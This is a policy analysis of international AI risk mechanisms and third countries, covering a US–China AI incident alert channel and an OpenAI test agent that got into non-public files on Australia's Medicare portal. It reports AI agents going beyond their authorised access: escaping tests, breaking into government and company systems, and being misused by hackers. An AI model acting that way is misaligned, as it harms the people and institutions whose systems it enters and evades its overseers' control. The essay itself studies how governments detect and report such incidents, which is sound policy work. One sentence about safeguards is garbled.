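# Do international AI risk mechanisms help third countries govern AI, or only set the terms they must act within?

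## What it means for a country to be able to govern AI

To govern artificial intelligence, a state has to find out what an AI system does, check what others tell it about the system, decide what to permit and enforce that decision. Most states must do this for systems that foreign companies build. Developers in the United States and China produce the leading frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day. Other governments usually encounter these models as finished products, and sometimes when attackers use them. In December 2025 hackers used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, which decided its safeguards, against government agencies in Mexico. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a book-length study of AI in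 developing countries.

Since the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments have been setting up standing arrangements to define, assess, report or respond to AI risks together. These risk mechanisms range from a channel for warnings between the United States and China to a UN panel of scientists. People disagree about whether they help the rest of the world, partly because the same mechanism can both help a country and constrain it. Suppose a health ministry joins other countries in keeping a shared list of AI failures. Its officials learn of failures they would otherwise have missed. They also start sorting their own cases under the list's headings, and a harm that fits no heading may drop out of their statistics.

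### Third countries and middle powers

A third country is any state other than the United States and China. The label covers both Germany and Malawi, so it says little about what a given state can do. A middle power is a third country with enough wealth, expertise or market size to bargain over terms, though scholars disagree about which states qualify and where their leverage comes from. Small and poor states lack this bargaining power for different reasons. A rich island may have skilled regulators but a market too small for companies to mind losing, while a large poor country may have millions of users but hardly any regulators.

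Much of the critical literature uses the term "Global Majority" instead of "third countries". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. Germany is a third country outside the Global Majority. India belongs to both groups, and its growing AI capabilities arguably also make it a middle power.

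Being a third country has not excluded states from international discussions of AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted which states had endorsed seven AI initiatives from outside the UN system, and the World Bank reproduces the result. The United States and six third countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) had endorsed all seven, while 118 countries had endorsed none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none from the group that includes Western Europe. The sharpest divide in the count is between rich and poor third countries, though the count excludes regional bodies and the UN's own work, and a signature is weak evidence of influence over a text.

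### The gap in capacity

HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited the World Bank study before the summit. He said it found 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams of specialists detect cyberattacks, contain them and get systems running again.

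The World Bank instead reports that high-income countries host more than 500 such teams, while six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association. The gap is large, but these figures don't give a ratio, because the first counts teams while the second counts countries and leaves out any team that has not joined FIRST.

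Citing FIRST, the World Bank (2025) found at least one operational cyber team in five of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa in 2024, and in ten of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa. Those numbers may have changed since, because FIRST's membership passed 820 teams in more than 110 countries during 2025, as SecurityBrief reported in *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Having a cyber team is only a proxy for the ability to act on an AI warning, and probably overstates it, because people who can restore a server may not know how to test a model.

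Regulators are short of money too. The World Bank reports that 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Even wealthy countries can struggle to enforce their decisions. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing the data of people in Italy, but the fine has not yet been enforced and the company has not deleted the data.

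Poor countries also use AI less. Rediff reported from the same study that by April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Low use reduces some risks, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but it doesn't protect a country from someone abroad who uses a model to break into a ministry's computers.

### Five kinds of mechanism

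Risk mechanisms fall into five kinds, and a single institution may combine several.

- Warning channels, through which one government tells another that something has gone wrong or soon may.
- Joint testing, in which AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models, some now under other names) examine models together or share methods and results.
- Shared definitions, meaning agreed wording for terms such as "AI incident" or "high risk", often in a technical standard or a reporting form.
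- Scientific assessment, in which a panel of experts sets out what researchers know and where they disagree.
- Audits, in which an outsider checks a company or a state against a list of requirements.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes an earlier survey that sorted 47 proposals for AI institutions by seven functions, including joint research and the distribution of benefits. It also adopts a classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate under general principles that specify proper conduct for a whole class of actions. A warning channel between two governments falls outside that definition. The two governments can run it under whatever principles they like, and a third country has no standing to invoke those principles.

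### Power over others and power over the terms

International relations scholars have a vocabulary for arrangements that inform and constrain at the same time. Barnett and Duvall's *Power in International Politics* (2005) classifies power along two dimensions. The first is whether power works through dealings between actors who are already formed or through the relations that make those actors what they are. The second is whether it runs directly from one actor to another or diffusely and at a distance. Combining the two dimensions gives four concepts, which are easy to illustrate with AI.

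Compulsory power is direct control over another actor, as when a government cuts off a neighbour's supply of AI chips. Institutional power is indirect control through rules and procedures. For example, the states that draft a reporting form decide what later members must report. Structural power comes from the positions that actors hold in relation to each other, such as host of a developer and buyer of its product. Productive power works through shared meanings. If officials everywhere take "AI risk" to mean cyberattacks and biological weapons, a minister worried about how much water data centres use will struggle to get that treated as a risk.

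Barnett and Duvall urge scholars to look for connections between the four concepts of power rather than treat them as competitors. This matters for risk mechanisms because a state may gain protection against compulsory power by joining an institution in which others hold institutional power over it. The political economist Susan Strange used "structural power" in a wider sense, to mean the power to shape the frameworks within which others act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to AI and counts finance and infrastructure, as well as rules, among those frameworks. On that view, a country could win the vote on every definition and still depend on others for chips, data centres and money.

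### The case for and the case against

One argument that international mechanisms help is that a government cannot act on a danger it does not know about, and developers and the governments that host them have much of the relevant knowledge. Another is that mechanisms spare governments the work of writing categories from scratch. In the World Bank's survey of senior officials, about 43 percent of respondents in low- and lower-middle-income economies named the absence of relevant policies, frameworks and standards as a key constraint on their government's own use of AI. A ready-made standard fills some of that gap with little work, and officials can adapt it later.

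A country also needs bargaining weight to govern AI. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta under the country's consumer, data protection and privacy laws, and Meta responded that it might leave the Nigerian market. The World Bank treats the episode as an argument for enforcing rules across borders. A company that loses little by leaving one country would lose a great deal by leaving twenty that act together. According to Natorski, states give up little when they cooperate, because their commitments are non-binding soft law and states remain the decisive actors in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out what they agreed.

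Okolo and Raji see a cycle in which investment, talent and computing power cluster in a few countries, companies there set de facto standards, their governments lead in writing the rules, and the rules entrench those countries' lead. Frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act gain ground without the participation of most Global Majority countries. In the best-known case, the "Brussels effect", foreign governments copy EU law or multinational companies apply it worldwide to avoid running two systems. Okolo and Raji argue that this compels countries to conform to frameworks that often overlook their own challenges.

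On this view, making a text voluntary does little to protect third countries, because it can still acquire legal force in the large markets. The World Bank notes that companies can use technical standards to show that they comply with binding requirements under the EU AI Act, and that laws in Colorado and Texas let companies that deploy AI cite an American government framework as a defence against liability. An exporter in Nairobi then has good reason to follow a text that Kenya may have had little part in writing. The World Bank, which favours standards, concedes that whoever writes them determines what "fairness", "safety" and "risk" mean. Developing countries supply only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards, and a seat is worth less to a poor country because the work is time-consuming, opaque and dominated by industry. Another danger is isomorphic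 mimicry, in which a government copies another's best practice into law but lacks the capacity to enforce it, so the law gives no protection.

The evidence supports the claim of exclusion better than the claim of compulsion. Six economies outside the EU have passed AI laws that apply across all sectors, without simply copying the EU's. Kazakhstan adopted the EU's risk tiers but added a second classification by how autonomous a system is. South Korea adopted similar duties for high-risk sectors but left out the EU's bans, and Japan's law has no penalties. None of the six is a low-income country, however, so their freedom to adapt may not extend to the states that Okolo and Raji worry about most.

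Okolo and Raji themselves describe a different sort of counterexample, the African Union's 2024 strategy. It sorts AI risks into environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values, including the erosion of native knowledge. These categories differ from Europe's and reflect experience with mining pollution and oil spills. But the strategy is non-binding, and it is harder to persuade a foreign developer to report under such categories than to write them.

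Both camps tend to picture a contest between states. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Chesterman (2026) objects to the "we" that Maas repeatedly calls on to govern AI, because the word obscures who would have to act and why they would want to. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves, but third countries hold an uneven share of those powers. Any of them can close its market, but the government of the country where a developer has its offices and staff has much more control over the company. Even in an intergovernmental body with equal votes, poorer members would have to wait for others to release information.

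### Five tests

These arguments are too general to show whether a particular mechanism helps a particular state. Five questions can help assess individual cases.

1. Information: does the state learn what it could not learn alone?
2. Technical means: can it check the claim itself?
3. Authority: can it refuse a system, attach conditions to it or penalise the company behind it?
4. A say in the rules: did it help write them, and can it change them?
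5. Room to differ: can it depart from them without losing access or trade?

The first three concern the state's capacity to govern, and the last two concern who sets the terms. A state can do well on one group and badly on the other. It can also have a legal power that it is afraid to use. The Nigerian case therefore counts as only a partial success on authority, because the company responded with a threat after the tribunal upheld the fine.

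Any answer has to compare international mechanisms with having none. Without one, a government can still draw on companies' own publications, the press, commercial security firms and its existing law, and these can be enough. In January 2026 the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because of its association with sexually explicit images of people who had not consented. The government lifted the ban five days later, after xAI had strengthened its safeguards, according to the World Bank. Philippine officials needed no international body to act on a harm that anyone could see. But when a flaw shows up only in a developer's internal tests, a government without a mechanism may have nothing to act on.

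The World Bank expects developing countries to fare badly without international cooperation. They may drop safeguards to attract investment, incompatible national rules will raise costs, and regulators will struggle to enforce their laws against companies abroad. The first of these is a forecast, while the Meta episode is evidence for the third. But joining an agreement can also leave a state worse off. Digital trade agreements increasingly restrict governments from requiring companies to disclose source code and algorithms, so a state that signs one may lose the legal power to inspect systems it could previously have demanded to see. A risk mechanism might also weaken a state's ability to govern AI if it had a similar clause, or if its meetings occupied a ministry's only two specialists.

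### A shared registry and a small state

In a hypothetical case, a dozen rich states set up a registry of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm. Companies and governments file reports on a common form. An island state with an economy of $2 billion a year, one cyber team and no AI laboratory joins two years later. Soon afterwards, the registry receives a report that a software agent used by the island's customs office has leaked passwords in three other countries.

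The registry does well at sharing information. The customs office can change its passwords the afternoon the leak is reported instead of reading about it months later. Much depends on the notification threshold, the level of seriousness at which members must report. If the founders set it at losses of $100 million, that is 0.005 percent of a $2 trillion economy but 5 percent of the island's. A failure that shut the island's only port for a week could fall below the threshold, and a neighbour with the same software would not be told about it.

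The cyber team can search its own logs for signs of the leak, but it cannot reproduce the fault or judge whether the developer's repair works. It has neither the model's internal records nor anyone trained to read them. If the developer declares the problem solved, the island has to trust that claim unless a safety institute elsewhere agrees to test the repair.

Membership adds no authority, so whether the customs office can suspend the product still depends on its contract and the island's law. The entry does make a suspension easier to defend in court, which is some help to a ministry with one lawyer. But the island's market is still small, so a threat to stop buying remains weak.

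The island had no say in the registry's form. Suppose it wants to add a heading for damage to local languages, but the charter requires all twelve founders to agree to any change. Its officials can easily keep a separate national list. They have less freedom to differ from the registry if lenders, insurers or trading partners begin to ask for incident records in its format, and almost none if members must write its definition of an incident into their own law.

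The registry gives the island more information than it would have without one, and about the same authority. The island is worse off only if joining requires it to give up a rule it would otherwise have kept. A middle power in the same registry might have helped draft the form, could ask its own institute to test the repair, and buys enough software that the developer responds to its requests. Three changes to the charter would help the island more than a vote would: a threshold that scales with the size of the economy, an open field for harms the founders did not foresee, and a right to ask another member's institute for a test.

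## The US–China channel for warning of AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel through which each government would warn the other of serious AI incidents. No third country belongs to it, but it still matters to other states because these two governments are the best placed to learn early that a frontier model has gone wrong. The channel may not be working yet, since on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as something the two countries were establishing.

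### From Geneva to Washington

The idea of a US–China channel dates from November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and authorised talks on the dangers of AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which relies on four attendees, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

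Washington sent technical experts to the dialogue, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the delegations differed because China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised forum on AI safety and national security.

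In November 2024, in Lima, the US and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only this use of AI and gave neither side a way to report an accident. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. More than two years passed without another official round of talks (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

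The administration changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer systems. Anthropic restricted access to it in spring 2026 for that reason, and the Los Angeles Times reported alarm about it in both capitals. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

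Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left out export controls on chips, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks. The exchange took place within trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). A few days later in Washington, Trump and Xi approved the channel and a continuing dialogue. Holding AI talks alongside trade talks gives them the attention of senior officials, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips can disrupt them.

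### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The meeting went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days earlier.

The talks' main result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military" operations, which are very different commitments. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi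 meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In these accounts, neither Bessent nor Xi explained how one country would warn the other of an AI incident.

The officials' dialogue was a separate event. The two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business publication, still described the next round as set for that month. There is no confirmation that officials met on the 27th, or of what they decided if they did. Any assessment of the channel therefore rests on the September agreement and officials' later statements about it.

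### Two names and two agendas

The two governments use different names for their dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

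The difference may be only in wording, since Trump's officials use "SI" for AI in general. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if the American label became a definition, a hospital tool that puts patients in the wrong order might not be covered.

Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary spoke more broadly of the risks and benefits of AI. A fuller Chinese agenda appeared in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Citing people on the Chinese negotiating side, it listed three aims:

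- agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a "major" one;
- settle which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what follows if it fails to;
- place AI governance in a wider framework, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

The second aim goes well beyond Bessent's public remarks, in which he has spoken of prompt warnings but not of a penalty for silence. The third also contrasts with his statement in May that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. An interview remark and an unnamed negotiator's wish list are weak evidence of policy, but they suggest that both governments have an audience beyond each other in mind.

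### How a warning would travel

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escapes from an American company's test and enters a Chinese power utility's network. The company has to notice and tell Washington. Officials there have to decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on, and someone has to reach a person in Beijing who understands the message. Chinese officials then have to decide whether the event was an accident or an attack.

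So far the governments have publicly settled only part of this route.

| Step | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The developer reports to its own government | Depends on domestic rules; no common reporting duty announced |
| That government applies a notification threshold | Undecided |
| A contact point sends the warning | Direct channel agreed; staff and host agencies not public |
| The other capital receives it | Both sides to be able to warn promptly; no public deadline |
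| The two governments respond | No public procedure |
| Someone tells other affected states | No public provision |

The channel depends on companies reporting incidents to their governments, which can't pass on warnings they haven't received. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America that both countries would need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold.

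Experts already disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in the same VOA report, expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. A threshold based on access would catch a break-in before anyone was hurt, but it might produce so many warnings that officials stopped reading them closely. A threshold based on harm would produce fewer warnings, but some would come after the harm had occurred.

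A hotline does not guarantee that anyone will answer. According to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the existing Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI agent copying itself between servers could do a great deal in that time.

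A quick warning may not reassure the country that receives it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but doubts that either side could now show the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not deliberate. To do so, Washington might have to hand over logs that reveal how the model works or where the utility's defences are weak. Triolo therefore thinks that whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

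### Proposals for the design

Two proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model. Under that agreement, American and Chinese military officials meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

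The proposed AI version would establish shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, notification procedures and reviews after incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The reviews could be especially useful to third countries if the two governments published them, because another state could then check its own systems for the same fault.

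Elmgren and Koh propose a smaller, voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts and exclude arguments over blame. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, while China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Regular messages about minor matters would keep the channel working.

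The proposal defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, would not count. The channel also would not handle clearly hostile acts that one state attributes to another.

The main disagreement over design is whether governments should be required to give warning. Elmgren and Koh prefer a voluntary channel because neither side would have to enforce anything. But a voluntary channel would also let a government keep quiet about an embarrassing failure. The Chinese negotiators reportedly raised the idea of consequences for silence, which addresses this problem. However, a government accused of hiding an incident could reply that it fell below the threshold for warning, and the two sides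 would end up arguing about compliance during an emergency. According to The Straits Times, Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A voluntary start therefore looks more likely, though it would miss some of the most important incidents.

Elmgren and Koh would begin with two countries, since a smaller group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing agendas. They propose "broader participation as conditions allow" but don't say who could apply or what the conditions would be. Third countries might influence the channel sooner through its shared reporting template, because one of the suggested starting points is a framework from the OECD, most of whose members are wealthy third countries.

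### What third countries stand to gain

Third countries don't need to join the channel to receive its largest potential benefit. If it stops Washington or Beijing from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, it may prevent a crisis that would spread to countries that host American bases, trade with China or share the same cables and cloud services. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, although he thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US–China relations could support.

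Third countries could also reuse the channel's definitions. A ministry that lacks its own scale for AI incidents could adopt one that both leading AI powers accept, and developers in both countries would already know how to report incidents using it. The ministry would have to check what the scale omits. A scale that puts loss of control and stolen models first may barely cover harms such as a welfare system wrongly rejecting thousands of claims.

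Third countries could also benefit from the reporting duties that Triolo thinks both governments need. If American and Chinese developers had to document serious incidents for their own governments, other governments could request those records. At present, they may not know there is anything to request. Being able to request these records might help third countries more than a seat in the dialogue, provided the US and Chinese governments don't classify them.

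### What they stand to lose

This arrangement gives third countries no direct warning. Under other regimes, including the one for nuclear accidents, states have a duty to warn other affected states, but neither government has announced a similar duty for this channel. The gap already matters in practice, since one of the incidents behind the recent interest in a hotline involved an OpenAI agent entering a government health portal in Australia.

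A third country that receives no warnings through the channel is worse off than before only if the channel takes away something it already had. For example, if Washington promised Beijing to keep the details of an incident secret, an American official who might once have called a counterpart in Canberra or Nairobi could feel bound to stay silent. The United States and China might also learn about a weakness in a third country's systems before that country did, and either could exploit it.

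The threshold is also a concern, because two states with large intelligence services and nuclear weapons will write it with their own dangers in mind. Triolo's trigger covers access to resources "in either country", which would be sensible for a bilateral arrangement but would leave out hospitals, ports and ministries in third countries.

The concern that the channel will set a precedent for other countries is harder to assess. Bessent's talk of rolling out American practices suggests an ambition to set terms for others, and a definition of an AI incident shared by the two main suppliers could spread through contracts without a treaty. But the two countries have not yet agreed on a definition, and a communication channel imposes no duties on states outside it. The case for concern would be much stronger if developers began to refuse reports that did not use the US–China categories.

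### A hospital in Accra

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and damages the patient records of a hospital in Accra, Ghana. The hospital's staff see the damage on Monday but assume criminals caused it. The hospital cancels operations and sends emergency patients elsewhere for two days. On Wednesday the company finds the intrusion in its logs and informs the US government.

Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have no reason to use the channel, because the hospital is in neither the United States nor China. Under Chan's, the kind of harm qualifies, but American officials might ask why Beijing needs to know. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, an incident at a single hospital might not require a large-scale response, but the same agent out of control in hospitals across several countries probably would. If Washington did send a warning, it would go to Beijing, so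 Ghana's government could be the last of the three to find out.

Ghana could still learn of it in other ways. The company might tell the hospital directly, the American embassy might tell a ministry, or Ghana's own cyber specialists might trace the intrusion. All of these depend on goodwill or local skill. Some third countries can draw on closer ties with the United States, as Australia, India and Japan do through the Quad's AI partnership.

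If the agent came from a Chinese company's test, Beijing would be in Washington's position and Ghana would be no better informed. If instead the hospital had downloaded a Chinese model and was running it on its own computers, the developer would have no logs, and the first people able to recognise the fault would be in Accra. They might have information that both Washington and Beijing needed, but the channel as announced gives Ghana no way to send it. Brookings lists how to treat open-source models among the questions the dialogue still has to settle.

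### The channel against the five tests

A third country receives no information directly through the channel, though it may benefit from better reporting inside the two countries or from published reviews. It gains no technical means, since any logs and test results would pass between the US and Chinese governments. Its authority does not change either, so Ghana could still suspend the product under its own law, but it would have to build the case from whatever evidence it could obtain.

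Third countries have no formal say in the rules. A middle power can at least hold its own talks with Beijing, as Britain did through the China–UK Dialogue on AI, and press Washington separately. Ghana would find both harder. Third countries currently do well on only one test, room to differ, because they have accepted no obligations and can define an incident however they like. That freedom will be less useful if developers come to keep records only in the two governments' categories.

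On present evidence, the channel does little to help third countries govern AI and sets few terms for them. Its most serious defect for them is that the United States and China can warn each other without telling the country where the damage occurred. The two governments could correct this without admitting new members by agreeing that whichever of them learns of an incident will tell the affected country at the same time as it tells the other.

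## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Something similar to the hypothetical case of the Accra hospital happened in Australia in June 2026. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into non-public files on a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The damage was slight. No international arrangement obliged anyone to warn Australia, so the case shows what a rich third country can find out using only its own institutions and the company's goodwill.

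### From the intrusion to the prime minister's office

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It got in on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

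OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

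Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known of the intrusion for about three weeks by then, but even after the meeting the government received no formal notice until the email.

### What the agent reached

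In its email, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or passwords. The government agrees that no personal details leaked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" for privacy, though his government's press release called it "unacceptable".

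Reports differ on how many systems were involved. In September investigators were examining three other systems, belonging to the health institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. In November the Guardian, as cited by Bot Mutiny, reported that the agent had accessed Services Australia data and three other systems, while Head Topics counted three websites in all. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of access, since the agent collected both public information and private files.

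OpenAI's descriptions also differ. The email mentioned program files and settings, but Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI later described the access as limited to aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government has not published the findings of its review, so outsiders can't settle either question.

### Who had to tell Australia

As far as the public record shows, nobody was required to notify Australia. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify. Australian law requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. But that duty falls on the organisation under attack, which cannot report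 an attack it hasn't noticed.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents either. California has a law on serious incidents at frontier developers, but reports under it go to state officials, not foreign governments.

The European Union had a stronger legal basis than Australia for expecting a report. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fortune gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. On 7 September, three days before the email to Services Australia, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI had therefore reported to a public authority outside the United States, but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so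 it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

There is no public sign that another government warned Australia. The US–China channel did not exist yet and, as announced, would not have carried a warning to Australia. The first notice in the tabled correspondence is OpenAI's email.

### How others found out

The victims of other intrusions in 2026 found out in different ways, seldom from a government. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Google admitted that Gemini got into the systems of three companies during tests in May, making it at least the fourth developer to admit such an intrusion, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал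 австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. A developer's public admission does not show when it told the affected companies. The quickest known notice went to the government of New South Wales. OpenAI told it of a separate hack within 48 hours, about a week before the company faced questions in Sydney, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

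### What Australia obtained

Albanese made the Medicare intrusion public in New York on 23 September, after speaking to Altman and complaining about the delay. OpenAI published an apology six days later.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said staff had seen the intrusion as a technical matter and so had written to technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even with partial information, and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI had also begun to monitor models in real time during training, which he credited for the quick notice to New South Wales.

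The inquiry also obtained evidence from Anthropic, which had not been accused of anything. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. The committee had only his word for this, but a government could hardly establish such a negative result by itself.

Meanwhile, the prime minister's department ran a rapid review with the country's cyber agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting by AI companies. Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. A bill is due in 2027. National standards, due by the end of 2026, are supposed to set out how companies should notify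 the government.

The police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics. Head Topics also reports that the agent broke no current law, but the absence of an investigation does little to support that conclusion. By the start of December, Australia had an apology, an explanation, some voluntary changes at OpenAI and a plan for legislation, but no penalty and no new duty in force.

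### Could Australia compel answers?

On one reading of the case, a middle power with a capable state and a valuable market doesn't need an international mechanism, because it can make a company answer. Australia got a senior executive to fly in within two weeks of the disclosure. It also got more than some American politicians had. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said in a post cited by Fortune that the company refused to answer.

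"Compel" is too strong, though, because Kwon came voluntarily and Altman stayed away. Australia could ask precise questions only because OpenAI had already told it about the intrusion. The government's own systems had not detected the agent, and it set up a taskforce partly to find out why. Pressure worked well once the facts were public, but it could not have produced the first warning.

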